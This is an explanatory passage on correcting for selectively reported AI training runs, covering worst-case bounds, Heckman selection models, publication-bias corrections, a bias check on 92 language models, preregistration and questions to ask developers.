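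The self-improving programs' gains came from both real learning and luck. Hu and Tang gave the model four examples of its failures before each round of rewriting. On a task of sorting questions by type, at least three-quarters of the first rewrites really improved on the original one-sentence instruction. In later rounds, across all the tasks, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace. Learning from failures helped most when there was an obvious fault to fix, and later gains were more likely to be luck. The scores that guided the rewriting could not reliably distinguish real gains from lucky ones, but scores on 600 questions never used for selection could.

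## How to correct for a filter

An outsider who knows how many models a developer trained can put limits on what the hidden ones were like, even without knowing why the developer hid them. To make a more exact estimate, the outsider must either model how the filter works or find a way to remove it.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose a developer trains ten models with the same recipe and reports four runs, all of them stable. If the other six were all unstable, 40% of the runs were stable. If the other six were fine, 100% were. Economists call these limits worst-case bounds. They assume nothing about the missing cases, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits the approach to work by Charles Manski in 1989. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the general rule:

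lowest possible rate = share reported × rate among those reported

highest possible rate = lowest possible rate + share unreported

If only three of the four reported runs were stable, the bounds would be 30% and 90%. The distance between the bounds always equals the unreported share, so more runs don't narrow them if the developer keeps hiding six in ten. With 1,000 runs and 400 reported, all stable, the bounds are still 40% and 100%.

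The bounds describe only the ten runs that took place, so they don't account for ordinary sampling error in estimating how often the recipe produces stable runs in the long run. If only four of the ten were stable, the long-run rate could be as low as about 15% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The same method works for averages if the quantity has a minimum and a maximum. If the four reported models average 80 on a test scored from 0 to 100, the average for all ten lies between 32 and 92. The cost of a run has no maximum, so the reported runs put no upper limit on the average cost.

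The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the resulting ranges were too wide to be useful. Many researchers instead assume that data are missing at random, which here means that the six hidden runs were like the four reported ones. The estimate is then exactly 100%. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and it is especially hard to accept when a developer chose which results to report after seeing them.

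Weaker assumptions can also narrow the bounds. In Manski's example, three clinicians' records give ranges of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% for the survival rate under a treatment. If their patients have the same chance of survival, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. Outsiders could do the same with three laboratories that used the same recipe and hid different shares of their runs. If the ranges didn't overlap even with a great many runs, the recipe can't have been equally stable in all three.

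Wide bounds may be enough for a decision. Suppose a laboratory can switch to the new recipe, known only to be stable between 40% and 100% of the time, or keep an old one that is stable 60% of the time. Compared with the better choice, it could lose up to 20 percentage points of stability by switching and up to 40 by staying. Manski recommends minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option with the smaller maximum loss, so the laboratory should switch. A more cautious laboratory that wanted the best guaranteed rate would keep the old recipe.

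### When nobody knows how many attempts there were

If the developer reports four stable runs but doesn't say how many it started, the lower bound depends on a number that outsiders can only guess.

| Runs started | Lowest possible share that were stable |
|---|---|
| 4 | 100% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 40 | 10% |
| 400 | 1% |

The upper bound is 100% in every row. Without a limit on the number of runs, four good runs show only that the rate is above zero, which a single good run would also show.

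The limit can come from a budget. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI could have afforded about nine more sets of full-length runs in 2024, so at least one such set in ten ended in models that the company used.

### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman proposed a way to estimate an average from filtered data. His method uses one equation for the outcome, such as a model's test score, and another for whether anyone observes it. In this example, a laboratory reports a run if its willingness to do so is high enough. That willingness depends on several factors, only some of which outsiders know, and the unknown ones may be correlated with the score. Heckman assumed that the unknown influences on reporting and on scores follow a joint normal distribution.

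*Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization* (2022) describes his procedure, which in terms of training runs goes as follows:

1. Take all the runs, reported or not, and estimate how the chance of being reported depends on features known for every run.
2. For each reported run, turn that chance into a correction term called the inverse Mills ratio. It is φ(c)/Φ(c), where Φ(c) is the chance of being reported and φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at c. The less likely a run was to be reported, the larger the term.
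3. Fit the reported scores to the runs' features and the correction term together. The fit shows how much of the average score is due to selection.

Suppose two groups of laboratories train equally good models. One group's funders insist on publication, so it reports 90% of its runs, while the other group reports 40%. The correction terms are 0.195 and 0.966. The reported scores average 70.8 in the first group and 73.9 in the second. Write m for the true average and k for the strength of selection:

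m + 0.195k = 70.8

m + 0.966k = 73.9

The solution is k = 4 and m = 70, to the nearest whole number. The laboratories that report 40% of their runs have published an average nearly 4 points too high.

This works because the funders' rule changes what the laboratories report without changing how good their models are. According to *Copula based generalized additive models with non-random sample selection* (2015), the method needs such a variable because the correction term is nearly a straight line over most of its range. Without the variable, it is hard to separate selection from the ordinary effects of a run's features. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) proposes a class of models that can do without one, though these also need a large sample.

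A single reported run gives one equation with two unknowns. The correction term would also be unknown, because the first step requires data on unreported runs.

### Correcting for publication bias

Scientific journals are a filter that statisticians have studied closely. Researchers often summarise a result by z, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and call it statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If journals are more likely to publish significant results, published estimates will tend to be too large.

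*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) uses the fishing-net formula with the chance of publication as the selection probability. The paper gives two ways to find out how that chance depends on z, which the formula requires.

One way to correct for a filter is to repeat a set of published experiments. Without a filter, an original study and a repeat of the same size are interchangeable, so pairs in which only the original is significant should be as common as pairs in which only the repeat is. If only the original is significant in 40 pairs and only the repeat in 4, significant results were ten times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones.

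The other way uses only the original studies. A small, imprecise study needs a larger estimated effect to reach significance, so if insignificant results are missing, small studies will report larger effects than big ones. This assumes that the true effects don't differ systematically between small and big studies.

Once the chances of publication are known, Andrews and Kasy correct each study separately. Their estimate is the true effect at which a published result would be equally likely to fall above or below the one observed. If a journal publishes every significant result and a tenth of the others, their formula corrects a published z of 2.1 to 0.9 and a z of 2.5 to 1.8, but hardly changes a z of 4.

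"Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias" applies its method to 18 laboratory experiments in economics that another team had repeated. It estimates that insignificant results were about 3% as likely as significant ones to appear in the data, or about 4% when using the original studies alone. After correction, the 95% intervals of 12 studies included zero, compared with 2 before. However, the team that repeated the experiments had picked a significant finding from each paper, so the 3% reflects that choice as well as the journals' decisions.

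Nobody can estimate the chances of publication from one study, because it can't show a pattern of missing results. But if researchers have estimated those chances from other studies, they can apply the correction to a single study. To correct a single training run this way, outsiders would need many comparable runs that had passed the same filter. They would also need to know how much the run's score could vary with the seed, which the run itself doesn't show.

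Another limit, which matters for AI, is that the method finds only relative chances of publication. If journals published half as many results of every kind, the estimates would stay the same, so they can't show how many studies are missing.

### A publication-bias check on 92 language models

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch et al., 2025) studies which design choices correlate with better test scores across 92 openly available language models. Because developers may be more likely to release a model with a new architecture if it does well, the paper also checks for publication bias.

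For each architectural choice, Liu and colleagues compared the models that had it with those that didn't on about six tests, adjusting for model size and the amount of training data. Noisy comparisons are the most likely to produce large effects by chance, so they fitted a line relating the effects to their standard errors and used it to estimate the effect at a standard error of zero. This technique, PET-PEESE, is common in reviews of medical and economic studies.

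| Architectural choice | What it does | Corrected effect on accuracy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embeddings | Encodes word order | +1.5 | 0.9 to 2.2 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the network's internal values in a steady range | +2.3 | 0.9 to 3.8 |
| Grouped-query attention | Saves memory by sharing some calculations | +3.4 | 0.6 to 6.3 |
| Learned position embeddings | Encodes word order in an older way | +5.4 | −7.2 to 17.9 |

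Liu and colleagues conclude that such choices matter only modestly compared with a model's size and data. That conclusion is reasonable for the first three rows, but the interval in the last row is too wide to show whether the effect is small.

The check also addresses only part of the problem. If developers had kept weak models with rotary embeddings private more often than other weak models, all six comparisons would be too favourable, and the fitted line could show no sign of it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some especially good or bad designs may never have been trained or reported, and write that "we cannot comment on them". The correction is rough even for the bias it targets. Andrews and Kasy warn that estimates from this kind of line are generally biased after selection, and here each line rests on about six points from the same set of models.

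### Removing the filter in advance

Developers can spare outsiders much of this work by committing themselves before they see any results, or by reporting everything afterwards.

| What the developer does | What outsiders learn | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Names one run in advance as the test | A result that nobody picked for being good | How other runs went |
| Registers every run before it starts | The number of attempts | The results of runs it never reports |
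| Logs restarts and discarded versions | How much repair and selection went into the final model | What another seed would have produced |
| Reports every seed | How much results vary by chance | Other recipes that failed earlier |

A run named in advance counts fully as evidence, like the cake that the cook named as her test. But outsiders have to know that it was the only run named. Otherwise, a developer could name a different run to each of ten customers and later remind only the customer whose run succeeded. A public register prevents this if it lists every run, with its recipe and the standard for success. Readers can then calculate worst-case bounds. If they also treat unreported runs as failures, developers have a reason to report good results.

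The clearest evidence that advance commitment matters comes from psychology, where some journals agree to publish a study before its results exist, whatever the results turn out to be. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers had positive results, against 44% of 71 papers in this format. Researchers might choose the format for riskier ideas, which could explain some of the gap. The format is also stronger than a register, which shows that an unpublished study exists but doesn't force anyone to publish it.

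A list of attempts is useful in medicine because nobody can work out from the drugs on sale how many candidates failed. Over 90% of the drug candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved, according to another figure Lee cites. The public register ClinicalTrials.gov lets readers look up what a trial set out to test and compare it with the outcome. The register makes it possible to calculate a base rate, but this doesn't show that registration leads companies to publish more of their failures.

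Machine learning researchers had not widely adopted advance registration by 2024, even though a major conference had held a workshop on it, according to Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) in *Position*. They attribute this partly to how fast the field moves and how often researchers need to change their plans. A log suits such work better than a fixed plan, because developers can record changes as they make them.

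Reporting every seed is easier. The PolyPythias team did it, and so did Kirouane and Petrocheilos with their Greek model.

Liu and colleagues came close to naming runs in advance. Their analysis of existing models suggested that a larger share of web text makes a model less truthful, so they trained three small models of their own to check. Accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell from 28.9% to 28.4% to 28.0% as the share of web text rose from 30% to 50% to 90%. They also reported an exception: on a second measure, the 50% model did slightly better than the 30% model. They list only one seed in their settings, so differences this small could be due to chance.

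No one can register planets before life begins on them. The nearest equivalent to such a register is a case that didn't have to occur for us to exist, such as a second origin of life.

### Whether failures are worth reporting

Reporting failures takes time, and most failed runs are not very interesting, but other people may waste far more time repeating them. If a failed run cost $100,000 and describing it costs $2,000, the description pays for itself when it has at least a 2% chance of preventing a repeat. Karl and colleagues make this argument for machine learning as a whole, where they think researchers waste a lot of computing power on ideas others have already tried.

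But the savings go mostly to other laboratories, and a company may not want to help its competitors. Karl and colleagues cite a game-theoretic study which found that publishing failures can benefit both researchers and society, but only if competition is not too fierce. Competition to build the best AI model is probably too fierce. Lee also lists competitive risk and intellectual property among the problems he hasn't solved. Companies have a good reason to keep the details of a failed recipe secret, but a weaker one to hide how many runs they started and how many failed, since competitors would learn much less from those numbers.

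Another objection is that a failure may show only that someone chose bad settings or made a programming error. Karl and colleagues answer that successes can be just as misleading. Lee cites a review of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids. The review found that 93% of the papers claimed to beat standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a comparison with a weak competitor. That is a fair point about unreliable successes, but it doesn't make an unexplained failure any more informative. Such a failure still rules out only the versions of an idea that someone tried, whereas a sound success shows that at least one version works.

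Lee wants to separate failures due to bad methods from sound experiments that found no effect, with a third category for unclear cases. He warns that publishing many careless reports could be worse than publishing none. He argues for publishing more failures mainly because language models can now search through reports that no person would have time to read. He hasn't tested this, though he cites a chemistry study in which training on failed reactions improved a model's predictions.

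Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate explaining failures from counting them. An explanation is useful only if someone has investigated what went wrong. For a count, a dull hardware fault needs only one line in a log, but omitting it would distort the failure rate. Karl and colleagues suggest that reviewers favour surprising failures of new methods, which is sensible for choosing papers to read. But a collection of surprising failures is a filtered sample, so it can't replace a complete log.

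### Questions to ask about a single reported run

Someone who reads about one successful run can ask the developer:

1. **When did you choose this run to report?** If it was before the run started, the result counts in full. If it was afterwards, the other answers matter more.
2. **How many runs did you start, and what happened to the rest?** The number alone gives worst-case bounds, and the results give the actual rate.
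3. **What result would have kept this run private?** A company that withholds models for poor coding may still give a fair picture of something unrelated to coding.
4. **How many different ideas did you try?** Twenty runs of one recipe and one run each of twenty recipes are different kinds of evidence. If the developer kept the best scorer, its score is probably too high.
5. **Did you use the test while training or choosing the model?** If so, ask for results on a test that played no part in either.
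6. **How much do results vary between seeds?** Repeats of a smaller model are some help if the developer can't afford to repeat the large one.
7. **Who else can check these answers?** A dated public register or an outside auditor with access to the logs is better evidence than the developer's word.
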